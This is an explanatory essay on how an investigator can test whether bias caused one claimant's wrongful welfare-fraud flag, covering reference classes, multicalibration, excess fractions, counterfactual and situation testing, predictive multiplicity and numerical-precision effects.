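Ms B complained about her own flag, but every test so far has compared groups. Suppose an investigator has shown that the model wrongly flags 12% of honest people in group B and 10% in group A, and that the agency has no good reason for the difference. This doesn't prove that bias cost Ms B her six weeks of payments, because an unbiased model would also have wrongly flagged some honest people in group B.

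### One wrong prediction

If the model scores a claimant at 30% and she turns out to be honest, the score may still have been right. About 70 of every 100 people with that score should be honest, and she is one of them. A single case can refute only a score of exactly 0 or 1. *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals* (Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point about patients. Two people whom even the best possible model cannot distinguish can have different outcomes, which "does not invalidate the prediction". The agency's flag was still an error, because it treated an honest woman as a suspect, but a sound score can lead to that error when the threshold is low.

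Testing a model's scores requires many cases. In *On Individual Risk* (2014), the statistician Philip Dawid explains how such tests work using weather forecasts. Suppose it rains every second day. A forecaster who always announces a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who correctly announces 0% or 100% each day. But the first forecaster fails a check of only the odd-numbered days, because it rains on all of them or none. Dawid's strictest test checks every set of days identifiable from the forecaster's own information, such as Tuesdays that follow two wet days. If two forecasters with the same information both pass, their forecasts must become nearly identical in the long run.

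That result is strong, but it applies only in the long run. Someone could change the forecasts for any finite number of days and still pass. So even a perfect record over an endless series of people would not determine what score any one of them should have had. Dawid doubts that a single person has a correct score. He would not want anyone to judge his forecasts as estimates of "objective" individual risks, because "there are no such things!"

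### Choosing a reference class

The philosopher Hans Reichenbach described the underlying difficulty in 1949, in a passage that *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) quotes. To find the probability of a single event, one must place it in a class of similar events, called a reference class. The same event fits into many classes, and its probability depends on which one is used. Dawid imagines a student, Karl, about to sit a statistics exam. His risk of failing could be his own failure rate in other subjects or other students' failure rate in statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ.

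Ms B's error rate has the same problem. Suppose that irregular earnings explain the whole gap between the groups, and that hers are irregular.

| Reference class | Share wrongly flagged |
|---|---|
| All honest claimants | 10.4% |
| Honest claimants in group B | 12% |
| Honest claimants with irregular earnings | 16% |
| Honest claimants with exactly her record | 100% |

All four figures are correct. Choosing the narrowest class doesn't help, because adding details shrinks the class until it contains only the person in question. For a fixed model, the error rate among honest people with one exact record is always either 0% or 100%, which only restates whether the model was wrong about them.

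*A Unifying Perspective* argues that this is not really a problem, since it troubles mainly those who think each event has one true probability. That may be right philosophically, but the agency will still want to quote 10.4% and Ms B 16%. As a practical matter, Dawid suggests that a statute specify which characteristics a risk assessment should consider. People could then appeal on the grounds that it left out something relevant, though they would have to make the case themselves.

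### What multicalibration adds

*Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) describes multicalibration as the requirement that scores be calibrated both overall and within every group in a large collection of groups, which may overlap. For example, about 30% of the claimants scored 30% would have to be fraudulent among people under 30, among people with irregular earnings, and among those in both groups. The choice of reference class then matters less, because the same scores have to match the frequencies in all of the chosen classes.

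*Outcome Indistinguishability* (Dwork, Kim and colleagues, 2020) generalises the idea. It compares a set of real claimants and their real outcomes with a copy in which the outcomes are drawn at random according to the model's scores, so that a claimant scored 30% has a 30% chance of being labelled fraudulent. The model is outcome indistinguishable if no test from an agreed collection can distinguish the real set from the copy by more than a small margin.

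This requirement gets stricter as the tester gets more access. It is fairly weak if the tester sees only the records and outcomes, and essentially equivalent to multicalibration if the tester also sees the scores. Some testers can also query the model about invented people, or even read its code. Dwork and colleagues show that, if certain computations are as hard as they assume, satisfying testers with this much access can require a far more complex model. A model could therefore pass every test based on its past predictions but fail once an auditor could query it. They conclude that auditors need to be able to query the system, not just see its old scores.

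None of this gives us a true probability for one person. Suppose 100 claimants each have a 30% chance of being fraudulent. Or suppose 30 of them are certain to be fraudulent and 70 are certain not to be, but nothing in their records distinguishes them. The outcomes would look the same. In fraud screening the second description is usually the accurate one, because each claimant has already either committed fraud or not, so the 30% measures the agency's uncertainty.

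Models that pass the same tests can also give different estimates for the same person. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate whether an ovarian tumour was malignant, varying the method, how tumours were measured, the hospital that supplied the data and the sample of training patients. They applied all the models to the same 100 patients. With 10,000 training cases per model, the middle 95% of the estimates for each patient spanned 39 percentage points on average, and 99 points for the patient with the widest range. When only the sample of training patients varied, the average span was 4 points. On average, the models distinguished malignant from benign tumours about equally well in both experiments.

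Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022), in *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, show how to settle many such disagreements. Suppose one model scores a group of 1,000 claimants at 30% on average and another scores them at 10%. The agency checks a sample and finds that 22% are fraudulent, so it lowers the first model's scores for the group by 8 points and raises the second's by 12. Each correction reduces that model's average squared error in the group by the square of the correction (0.0064 and 0.0144). The agency then looks for another large group on which the models disagree. Because the error can't fall below zero, the process soon ends with two models that agree about nearly everyone.

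The method needs both sides to accept the same data, so it would not settle a dispute between hospitals that measure tumours differently. It guarantees that the models will agree about almost everyone, but they may still be wrong. Roth and colleagues ask what to tell Kasey, one of the 1% of people about whom the models still disagree. The researchers cannot tell him anything about his true probability. But because few people are in his position, an agency can send their cases to a panel of experts or use whichever score is more favourable to them.

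More data would reduce the disagreement, but halving the permitted error takes roughly eight times as many cases, because the number needed for multicalibration grows with the cube of the precision. Until recently, the methods that achieved this rate produced randomised models, which could give the same record different scores on different runs. Noarov and Roth (2026), in *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction*, found a method that needs no more data than they do and always gives the same record the same score.

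### Errors that repeat on the same person

A fixed score is easier to defend than a random one, but it also means the same people are wrongly flagged each time. If we know only that a claimant is honest and belongs to group B, the group's 12% false positive rate is a fair estimate of their chance of being wrongly flagged, but it doesn't describe well how the harm is distributed.

Suppose the agency runs its model every month for a year. If each run carried an independent 12% risk, the model would flag about 1,490 of the 1,900 honest people in group B at least once, most of them only once or twice. But if their records stay the same, the model will flag the same 228 people all twelve times and never flag the other 1,672. In both cases, the false positive rate is 12% and the wrong flags total 2,736.

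Using the same model elsewhere spreads its errors further. *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (Cen and Raghavan, 2022) describes a hypothetical fraud model that works well for most people but misjudges a few. If many welfare agencies use it, they all refuse the same few people. Those refusals can then shape the data for later models, which go on refusing them. Human officials also make mistakes, but their mistakes tend to vary from one official to another.

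Models from different developers can also reject the same people, as the pymetrics study found for models from a single company. In *Monocultural Biases*, Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026) gave ten openly available language models a job vacancy and two invented applicants, and asked which one to interview. They tested each model in its base version, trained only to predict text, and in its post-trained version, trained further to follow instructions. They counted an applicant as excluded if at least nine of the ten models chose the other applicant in more than half of 20 trials.

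The base models excluded 5.6% of applicants, and the post-trained models excluded 17.3%. If ten models each rejected half of all applicants independently, about 1.1% would count as excluded under this definition. Among the post-trained models, the exclusion rate was 20.1% for applicants whose graduation dates put them between 45 and 58, and 14.5% for those between 22 and 35.

These rejections haven't been shown to be errors. One applicant in each pair had to be rejected, and most of the increase came from the models agreeing more about qualifications, which could mean they had become better judges. The age gap is harder to defend on those grounds, because the researchers compared versions of the same profile that differed only in the name and graduation date. If the models share a mistaken view of an applicant, applying to another employer may not help.

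### The excess fraction

Although the group rates cannot identify which errors bias caused, they can give an idea of how many there were. At group A's rate of 10%, the model would have wrongly flagged 190 of the 1,900 honest people in group B. It flagged 228. The 38 additional errors are one-sixth of the total, and this share is the excess fraction:

excess fraction = (group's rate − comparison group's rate) ÷ group's rate = 1 − (1 ÷ risk ratio)

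The risk ratio is the group's rate divided by the comparison group's rate, here 1.2. The rates don't show whether Ms B's flag is one of the 38. The fraction is also an estimate, with a 95% interval from about 4% to 28%.

In the police face searches, the false positive rate was 5.5% for Black subjects and 0.04% for White subjects, so the excess fraction is about 99%. Even if the true rate for White subjects were ten times as high, the excess fraction would still be about 93%.

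Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to estimate how many cases of a disease an exposure caused. *The Probability of Causation* (Dawid, Musio and Murtas, 2017) examines what it implies for one person. In the paper's example, 30% of people who take aspirin for a headache recover, compared with 12% of those who don't. Ann took aspirin and recovered. The probability that the aspirin caused her recovery is at least 60% and could be as high as 100%, because nobody can observe what would have happened to the same people without it.

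The same reasoning applies to group B. Suppose an unbiased model would wrongly flag 10% of the group's honest members, and let x be the number of honest members whom only the actual model flags.

| Honest members of group B | Unbiased model flags | Unbiased model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual model flags | 228 − x | x | 228 |
| Actual model does not flag | x − 38 | 1,710 − x | 1,672 |
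| Total | 190 | 1,710 | 1,900 |

No cell can be negative, so x lies between 38 and 228. The lower left cell contains x − 38 honest members of group B whom the bias helped, since the unbiased model would have flagged them. If there are none, x is 38 and the bias caused exactly one-sixth of the errors. But if the biased model gives too much weight to frequent moves and too little to late forms, it might not flag 62 honest late filers in the group whom the unbiased model would have flagged. In that case x is 100, and the bias caused 44% of the errors. The excess fraction is therefore only a lower bound unless we assume that the bias helped nobody in the group.

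The calculation also assumes that the groups are otherwise comparable, so an unbiased model would have the same false positive rate in both. If irregular earnings explain the gap and no available record would help, an unbiased model might still flag 12% of honest people in group B, and bias would explain none of the 38 excess errors. If group B's honest members were easier to recognise than group A's, the unbiased rate for group B might be 6%, and at least half of the errors would be excess. Dawid and colleagues warn that assumptions of this kind are "highly restrictive" and often inappropriate.

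The share of errors caused by bias also depends on the reference class. Suppose the whole excess falls on the 500 honest members of group B who move often. The model flags 88 of them, while an unbiased model would flag 50. Both models would flag 140 of the other 1,400. If the bias spared nobody from being flagged, it caused 43% of the errors among frequent movers and none of the others. The investigator would learn more from how often Ms B has moved than from the one-sixth figure for the whole group.

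An agency can run a different model on Ms B's record, whereas Ann can never find out how her headache would have gone without the aspirin. But the agency still has to decide which model to run. Dawid and colleagues note that Ann might have taken three aspirins, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head, and each alternative poses a different causal question. Similarly, a model that requires payslips and one that doesn't use earnings could give different answers about Ms B.

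### More likely than not

Civil courts commonly ask whether the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. Some experts translate this into a risk ratio above 2, because the excess fraction is then above one half. By this rule, the false matches in the police searches would easily count as caused by the gap, but Ms B's flag, with a risk ratio of 1.2, would not.

If the groups are comparable, a ratio above 2 implies a probability above one half. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) points out that the converse doesn't hold, because the excess fraction is only a lower bound on the probability, which can exceed one half even when the ratio is below 2. So Ms B would have failed to prove her case by this method, but the agency would not have disproved it.

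*Causality and Association* (2007) reports objections from both sides. Some argue that the lower end of the ratio's confidence interval should be above 2, because the ratio is an estimate. Others point out that an exposure can bring forward a harm that would have happened later anyway, in which case a simple count of cases understates its effect. For example, if a biased model flagged someone in March whom an unbiased model would have flagged in November, the annual totals would be the same.

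The rule also treats everyone in the group alike. At a ratio of 1.2, none of the 228 would win, although bias harmed at least 38 of them. All of them could win if the ratio were 3, even though up to a third would have been flagged anyway. Compensation in proportion to the excess fraction would avoid this all-or-nothing outcome. If a wrong flag costs an honest person £800, the agency would pay each of the 228 about £133 for the bias, or £30,400 in all. The total equals the cost of 38 errors, but the agency would underpay the people whom the bias harmed and overpay the rest.

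A deeper objection is that a statistic about a group is the wrong kind of evidence against a particular defendant. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo with 1,000 spectators, only 499 of whom had paid. Any given spectator is more likely than not to be a gatecrasher, but few people would want a court to make one of them pay on that evidence alone. The objection applies at least as strongly to an agency that stops a claimant's income because of her score.

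### The right to be an exception

Cen and Raghavan point out that accuracy is an average, so a rule can be accurate across many people and still be wrong for one of them. Every rule has exceptions, and nobody can list them in advance, because anyone who could would correct the rule. They conclude that people have a right to be an exception, meaning that a decision-maker should not presume that the rule fits a given person, and should check more carefully that it does when the decision could do more harm.

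They propose judging this care by how serious the harm would be, how much relevant information about the person the rule uses, and how much uncertainty remains. More information is not always enough. A model that adds a patient's height and weight at every age has fewer similar patients to learn from. And no prediction that a newborn will commit murder would justify locking the child up for life, even if it used everything anyone could know about the baby.

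The right concerns how a decision is made, not whether the prediction is correct. A judge who sentenced people by tossing a coin would violate the right of everyone sentenced, even those who happened to get the proper sentence. A careful decision can be wrong without violating anyone's right. The right is therefore useful when nobody can establish the truth, as when a judge refuses bail and so never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court.

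Ms B's agency does badly by this standard. Only 26% of the people its model flags in group B have committed fraud, and only 29% of those it flags overall. A flagged person is therefore probably honest, but the agency stops her income before anyone looks at her bank statements. That is careless towards all 1,388 flagged people, including the 400 who are guilty. Writing to each of them to ask for a payslip would need much less justification.

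The right would also cover unfairness that discrimination law may miss. *Protected Grounds and the System of Non-Discrimination Law* (Gerards and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2022) describes Dutch insurers that charged drivers more if their apartment number included a letter, such as 4A. An apartment number is not a protected characteristic.

Cen and Raghavan suggest enforcing the right through a procedure modelled on American employment law. The person first shows that the decision-maker neglected the harm, the available information or the uncertainty. The decision-maker can reply that doing better would have taken too many resources or harmed others disproportionately. The person can still win by proposing an alternative that avoids both problems, as Ms B could do by pointing to the payslip.

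The proposal is less clear about how much care is enough, and it leaves measuring harm to other work. Its advice to choose the less harmful option when in doubt works better for benefits than for bail, where releasing the wrong person may harm someone else.

### Huq's case for audits

In *A Right to a Human Decision*, which covers only decisions by the state, the legal scholar Aziz Huq rejects a general right to have a person make the decision. He proposes instead a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", by which he means one that also respects due process, privacy and equality. In his Psyche essay, *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, he argues that regulators should enforce this right mainly through compulsory audits or an ombudsman, because individual appeals give a distorted picture of a system's faults.

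One of his arguments is that human review tends to add mistakes, a finding he traces to the psychologist Paul Meehl's work in 1954. Whether it does so here depends on how often the flags are right. Suppose reviewers reach the correct answer in 80% of cases, whether the person is honest or not. If they reviewed all 1,388 of the agency's flags, they would clear 790 honest people and wrongly clear 80 fraudulent ones, which would cut the errors among flagged people from 988 to 278. But if 950 of every 1,000 flags were right, the same reviewers would raise the errors from 50 to 200. Huq's own example from Michigan looks more like the first case. About 85% of the fraud findings that the state's MiDAS software made alone on unemployment claims were false, compared with about 44% when people worked with it. (The two sets of claims may have differed, and 44% is still terrible.)

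His argument about who appeals is stronger. Families with money and confidence are more likely to challenge a low exam grade, even when it is correct. Suppose 60% of the honest people flagged in group A appeal, but only 30% of those in group B do, and the same reviewers hear both groups' appeals.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest people flagged | 760 | 228 |
| Appeal | 456 | 68 |
| Cleared on appeal | 365 | 55 |
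| False positive rate after appeals | 5.2% | 9.1% |

Appeals help both groups, but they widen the gap from 2 points to nearly 4. An agency could avoid this by reviewing every flag before stopping anyone's payments. The right Cen and Raghavan propose requires care before the decision as well as a way to contest it afterwards, so Huq's objection applies to only part of their proposal.

Audits can measure calibration only in groups large enough to test, and only against recorded outcomes. The American health model was well calibrated for cost, but it understated how ill Black patients were. Audits also miss facts that the data have no field for. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, describes a system for allocating home care whose assessment included foot problems. An assessor recorded none for one person because that person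 was an amputee. A reviewer who met the person would have seen the mistake at once, but an auditor comparing scores with outcomes might never have found it.

An audit could have found the 2-point gap at Ms B's agency, which she had no way to measure, but it would not have restored her payments. A review of her case could have restored them within days. To protect her for long, the agency would also have had to record why it cleared her, because otherwise the same model would have flagged the same record the following month.

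## Examining one harmful prediction step by step

Group statistics can support Ms B's complaint, but an investigator has to test her flag directly to say anything definite about it. The easiest checks come first, because finding a simple fault may make the others unnecessary.

1. Preserve the input, the score, the threshold and the version of the model.
2. Establish what was wrong, and by what standard.
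3. Look for faulty data or software.
4. Measure how far the score was from the threshold.
5. Change the characteristic and run the model again.
6. Compare the person with similar people in other groups.
7. Find out whether retraining the model, or running it differently, changes the result.
8. Relate the findings to the group's error rates.

### The record and the error

Agencies retrain their models and update their files, so a score can become impossible to reproduce within months. Ms B's file now contains an investigation that had not happened when the model flagged her. The investigator needs the record exactly as the model received it, the unrounded score, and details of the software and hardware. The investigator should then run the model on that record. If the new score differs, either the preserved material is incomplete or the system produces different scores from the same input,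 and the investigator needs to know which before going further.

Suppose the model scored Ms B at 0.23 and the agency flags everyone above 0.20. The flag was wrong because she was honest, but the score may have been sound. The agency stopped her payments during the check under a policy that the model had no part in. An investigator who doesn't separate the score, the flag and the payment stop may blame the model for a rule that a manager wrote.

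The investigator next looks for ordinary faults in the data. Ms B's file might contain another claimant's earnings, or the office might have mislaid her form and recorded it as late. The investigator corrects the entry and runs the model again. If the score drops to 0.12, she has found the cause, but she should still check how often the fault occurs in each group. If the software that matches claimants to tax records fails more often on names common in group B, the fault is also a source of bias.

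Ms B's score was only 0.03 above the threshold, so a small influence could have changed the result. Changing the result for a claimant scored at 0.60 would have taken a large influence. Being close to the threshold is not evidence of bias, because honest people in both groups have scores near it.

### Changing the characteristic

A counterfactual test runs a model again on the same case with a characteristic or its proxies changed. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, describes an algorithm that does this for every decision made by hiring software. The auditor first divides the features into qualifications, which a fair system may use, and protected characteristics with their close proxies. The algorithm resets the protected features to the values of the most favoured group, leaves the qualifications alone and scores the applicant again:

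shift = original score − score after the change

A negative shift means the protected features lowered the score. If the two scores fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the decision has flipped. The method needs two queries per decision and no access to the model's internals.

Barach tried it on a model trained on census data, treating a predicted income above $50,000 as a decision to advance an applicant. One applicant scored 28.1, a rejection. Resetting sex, age and race raised the score to 66.3, enough to advance. The algorithm's explanation attributes 9.83 points to sex, 7.16 to age and 4.52 to race. These add up to only about 21.5 points of the 38-point increase, probably because the explanation relies on a simplified linear copy of the model, and the breakdown is therefore less trustworthy than the total.

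In the census test, 8.0% of decisions flipped, but only 0.90% changed from rejection to advancement. The other flips were for people who had advanced and would have been rejected. A flip therefore shows that the protected features affected the decision, but we need its direction to tell whether they harmed the person.

An earlier version of the algorithm measured what share of a score came from protected features. It did worse than guessing at identifying flipped decisions, because even a large influence doesn't change the decision for someone far from the threshold. Ranking decisions by the size of the shift worked much better. Reviewing the top 5% found 55% of the applicants harmed, compared with 6% when reviewers chose cases by group. This comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, since the same two scores define both the shift and the harm. Barach treats a large shift as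 a sign of possible harm rather than proof of it.

The test's main weakness is that it leaves some proxies in place. Reversing every flipped decision raised women's selection rate from about 8% of men's to 45%, still far below the four-fifths threshold. Barach attributes the remaining gap to education and working hours, which the test treats as qualifications but which also correlate with sex. The problem is worse at Ms B's agency, because its model has no column for group. Changing her group therefore changes nothing, and a test that stopped there would pass a model that discriminated entirely through proxies.

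### Many pairs and McNemar's test

Suppose members of group B have, on average, moved house two more times in the past five years than members of group A. Ms B has moved five times. When the investigator changes this to three, her score falls to 0.15 and the flag disappears, which shows that house moves mattered in her case. To find out whether they count against group B systematically, the investigator subtracts two moves from the record of each of the group's 1,900 honest members.

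| | Flagged with altered record | Not flagged with altered record |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged with real record | 176 | 52 |
| Not flagged with real record | 14 | 1,658 |

McNemar's test, a standard method for paired yes-or-no results, uses only the 66 people whose result changed. If the change favoured neither direction, about half of them should have moved each way. The test statistic is

(|52 − 14| − 1)² ÷ (52 + 14) = 20.7

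which corresponds to a p-value of about five in a million. When fewer than 25 results change, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, calculate the p-value exactly, as one would for coin tosses. If six people had lost their flags and three had gained one, it would be 0.51. Either way, the p-value concerns whether the imbalance would recur among other claimants. The 66 changes themselves are facts about this model.

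The excess fraction, calculated from the group rates, implied only that bias caused at least 38 of the 228 wrong flags. If subtracting two moves is the right correction, the table shows that bias caused 52 of them, including Ms B's.

The p-value can be high even when the characteristic affects people's results. If 33 people had lost a flag and 33 had gained one, the p-value would be 1, even though their house moves would have changed the results of all 66.

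The design of the pairs can also make the test useless. Yashwant and colleagues used language models to write 100 fictional CVs for each of five jobs, then produced nine altered versions of each CV, changing details such as sex, age or disability. For each version, they ranked the 100 altered CVs against one another and shortlisted ten. Between 1.6% and 3.2% of candidates moved on or off the shortlist. But because the shortlist has a fixed length, the numbers leaving and entering are always equal, so McNemar's test can never detect an imbalance. Altering one CV at a time and leaving the others unchanged would avoid this.

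Rewriting a CV may also accidentally make the candidate look less qualified. Yashwant and colleagues check for this by comparing how well the two versions match the job, but they measure the match with the same score they are testing for bias. If the score falls, they cannot tell whether the qualifications changed or the system treated them differently. A human reader or a separate model would be a better check.

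### A person who could not exist

If a tester changes a claimant's sex from female to male but leaves six months of maternity leave on the record, the model scores a person who could not exist. Its output is then weak evidence of how it treats men. Subtler versions of this problem arise whenever a characteristic affects the rest of someone's life.

The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann made the best-known criticism of this kind. As *Counterfactual Situation Testing* (2023) summarises it, race is a social construct whose effects appear in seemingly neutral facts such as income or address. Changing race while holding those facts fixed assumes that they have nothing to do with race. Kasirzadeh and Smart, in *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021), ask what race would have to be for someone to remain the same person if their race were changed. They suggest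 that the test may make sense only if race is a biological attribute, a view few scholars of race accept.

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, offer a partial answer, which is to change the characteristic together with everything it causes. Let A be the protected characteristic and X the other recorded facts. A prediction is counterfactually fair if, for a person with A = a and X = x, and for every other value a′,

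probability of each prediction had A been a = probability of each prediction had A been a′

The calculation needs a causal model, a set of equations for how each fact about a person depends on others and on unrecorded background factors. Suppose that, in this model, belonging to group B adds two house moves because of seasonal work. The investigator first infers from Ms B's five moves that her background factors account for three. The investigator then sets her group to A in the causal model. Finally, the investigator recalculates her record, which now shows three moves, and runs the fraud model on it. The causal model therefore gives a reason for subtracting two moves, which looked like a rough adjustment before.

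Under this definition, ignoring a characteristic can make a model less fair. In an example from Kusner and colleagues, aggressive drivers prefer red cars, and so do members of one race, who drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer that prices by colour alone overcharges members of that race. A linear model that uses both race and colour can separate the two reasons for owning a red car, and its prices are counterfactually fair.

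Fairness of this kind may make predictions somewhat less accurate. When the researchers predicted the first-year grades of American law students, the typical error was 0.873 for the model that used every feature, and 0.918 and 0.929 for their two fair models.

A more serious difficulty is that nobody can fully verify the causal model. Kusner and colleagues acknowledge that infinitely many sets of equations fit the same data, even data from experiments. If the agency's experts said that group B's additional moves had nothing to do with belonging to group B, Ms B's altered record would still show five moves and her flag would stand. *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges With Causal Fairness* (2022) argues that causal models with independent background factors, a common assumption, often cannot produce the correct counterfactuals. Joshi (2025) left causal tests out of *Detecting Statistically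 Significant Fairness Violations in Recidivism Forecasting Algorithms* because existing research did not support any causal diagram.

Kusner and colleagues address whether race or sex can be a cause at all by treating "changing race" as shorthand for many specific changes, some of which are feasible. For instance, experimenters can change the race an employer perceives by putting different names on identical job applications. *A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes backtracking counterfactuals instead. These explain a changed fact by different background conditions, so no one has to alter race in isolation.

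These replies make the test more defensible, but an investigator still has to choose a causal model. The practical course is to list several models that informed people consider plausible, including the agency's, and repeat the test under each. If Ms B's flag disappears under all of them, her case does not depend on which of them is correct.

### Who counts as similar

An investigator can also compare Ms B with real people. In 2012 the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork and several colleagues proposed individual fairness, the principle that similar people should get similar results. de Raaij (2026), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, states it for two people x and y as

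D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here M gives a person's chances of each outcome, D is the distance between two people's chances, and d is the distance between the people themselves. A fixed threshold usually breaks this rule, because a claimant scored at 0.201 loses her payments while a nearly identical one scored at 0.199 keeps them. A model that gives everyone the same result satisfies the rule but is useless. The hardest part is choosing d. De Raaij mentions the idea of asking random people how alike two individuals seem and training a model on their answers.

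Situation testing applies the same principle to a single complaint. The investigator finds the people whose records are most like the complainant's, both in her own group and in another, and compares the two sets of results. Suppose the investigator picks 50 honest claimants from each group who match Ms B on earnings, household and late forms. The model flagged 30 in group B and 14 in group A, a gap of 32 percentage points with a 95% interval from 14 to 50. With only 10 people from each group and similar rates (6 and 3 flagged), the interval would run from −12 to 72. Adding people makes the estimate more precise, but each person added is less like Ms B.

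Now suppose the investigator also matches people on house moves and finds that the model flagged 30 in group B and 29 in group A. The gap was bound to be small, because a model that doesn't use group as an input gives the same score to people who match on every feature, whichever group they belong to. The choice of features to match on can therefore decide the result of the comparison before anyone looks at the data.

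*Counterfactual Situation Testing* (Alvarez and Ruggieri, 2025) uses a causal model to make that choice. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and 7,048 in her account. Ordinary situation testing would compare her with men who have similar finances. The paper's method first calculates that if she were a man, she would have a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852. It then compares the women most like her with the men most like this hypothetical man.

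The bank could reply that a loan is equally hard to repay on a salary of 35,000, whoever earns it. That is a reasonable defence if repayment is what matters, but it doesn't address why the salary is lower. The equivalent defence for house moves is weaker, because moving house is not fraud and the agency would have to show that moving predicts it.

In their experiments, Alvarez and Ruggieri's method found more possible cases of discrimination than ordinary situation testing did. Some occurred in a model that was counterfactually fair. This can happen when a borderline complainant and her counterpart get the same decision, but people similar to her get different decisions from people similar to her counterpart. Testing sex and race separately also missed some discrimination against people who belonged to both disadvantaged groups.

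### Would another model have flagged her?

Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which researchers call predictive multiplicity. Marx, Calmon and Ustun (2019), in *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification*, measure it by discrepancy and ambiguity. Discrepancy is the largest share of predictions that could change if an agency replaced its model with one about as accurate. Ambiguity is the share of people for whom at least one such model gives a different prediction. In the COMPAS data, a model only 1% less accurate than the best one gave different predictions for over 17% of people, and the choice of model affected the predictions for 44%.

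When two models make different yes-or-no predictions about the same person, one of them must be wrong, so the share of people they disagree about cannot exceed the sum of their error rates. The benefit agency's model is wrong about 10.9% of claimants, so another model that was wrong about 11.9% could disagree with it about at most 22.8%.

For one person, the simplest test is to retrain the model on resampled data, as one would to estimate variance, and count how many versions flag her. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, trained 100 models on COMPAS data in this way. All of them predicted that one defendant would reoffend, but they split about evenly over another. The researchers measure such disagreement with self-consistency, the chance that two of the models agree about a person. If n₁ of n models flag her and n₀ do not,

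self-consistency = 1 − 2 × n₀ × n₁ ÷ [n × (n − 1)]

If 96 of 100 models flagged Ms B, her self-consistency would be 0.92. If 54 did, it would be 0.50, and the flag would have depended on which claimants happened to be in the training data. Such harm is arbitrary, but it isn't evidence of bias against group B. Cooper and colleagues, using another type of model, found self-consistency close to 0.5 for nearly a quarter of the COMPAS defendants they tested.

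Predictions can be more arbitrary for some groups than for others. On a census dataset, the same researchers found less consistent predictions for men than for women. If honest people in group B got arbitrary decisions more often than those in group A, without a good reason, that pattern would be biased even if no individual flag could be traced to group membership. High self-consistency doesn't prove that a prediction is good, since every version of a model can make the same mistake.

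Some systems are more stable than COMPAS. Prisons in Catalonia have used the RisCanvi tool since 2009 to estimate who will reoffend. Singh and Castillo (2026), in *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, built 78 alternatives to it with similar accuracy and similar gaps between groups. The weights on individual features varied widely, but two models picked at random gave the same prediction for 91% of the people in the test. All 78 gave the same prediction for nearly 70%, and most disagreements involved people near the threshold.

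For the disputed cases, Singh and Castillo suggest giving each person the lowest risk score that any of the models produces. This cut the false positive rate to 27.8%, from 43.0% for single models, but raised the false negative rate from 17.0% to 31.1%. RisCanvi's false negative rate was 84.3%. The rule suits punitive decisions made on doubtful evidence, but it needs a limit on the number of models, because with enough of them almost anyone would get a low score from at least one.

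When a person makes the final decision, a different score may not change the outcome. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a way to test this, used in college admissions, by randomly choosing which of two equally accurate models' scores a reviewer sees. Ms B's agency stops payments as soon as the model flags someone, so changing the flag in her case would change the outcome.

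### The same model on different hardware

The same trained model can give different results on different computers because they round numbers differently. In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) measured how much this matters by changing only the numerical settings while keeping the model, records, threshold and audit method fixed.

A small language model made 204,204 yes-or-no decisions about income, employment, mortgages and hospital readmission. Switching to a faster, less precise form of arithmetic changed 41 of them on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another, and the reported overlap implies that only about 22 changed on both. Every changed decision had originally scored close to the threshold. None of the planned, unweighted fairness tests gave a different result, but in a later check with survey weights, one gap rose from 0.04999 to just above the limit of 0.05.

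Settings that companies use to run models more cheaply had larger effects. FP8, a format that stores each number in 8 bits, changed up to 4.1% of the small model's decisions on one task. In a larger model that predicted who was employed, FP8 raised the share of people selected from 45% to 54%. The gap between men's and women's selection rates fell from 5.67 to 4.17 percentage points, so the model passed a test with a 5-point limit that it had failed at full precision.

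That does not make FP8 fairer, because when Zhang and Chu had both versions select the same number of people, the FP8 gap was 5.41 points and the model failed again. At the original thresholds, the only pass-or-fail verdicts that changed were ones the sample was too small to settle, and no setting changed a result under the four-fifths rule.

Ms B's score was 0.03 above the threshold. Rounding at full precision is very unlikely to have pushed it over, but using a compressed version of the model might have. The investigator should rerun her record at least twice on the settings the agency actually used, and then at high precision. If the flag appears in some runs but not others, the agency cannot defend it as the model's stable prediction for her record.

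### Cases judged by a language model

A language model usually generates text partly at random, so it can give different results for the same file. If it flags a file 90% of the time, two runs on that file will give different results 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). An investigator who changed a name, ran the file once more and saw the flag disappear would therefore have very little evidence that the name made the difference.

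She needs to run each version many times. Suppose the model flags Ms B's real file in 180 of 200 runs and an altered file in 150 of 200. The difference is 15 percentage points, with a 95% interval from about 8 to 22, so the alteration probably affects the result. *Position* (2026) recommends paired prompts with the same settings for how the model picks words, because otherwise the effect of the wording gets mixed up with the effect of the group. Testing harmless changes, such as replacing one group B name with another, also helps show how much any rewording changes the result.

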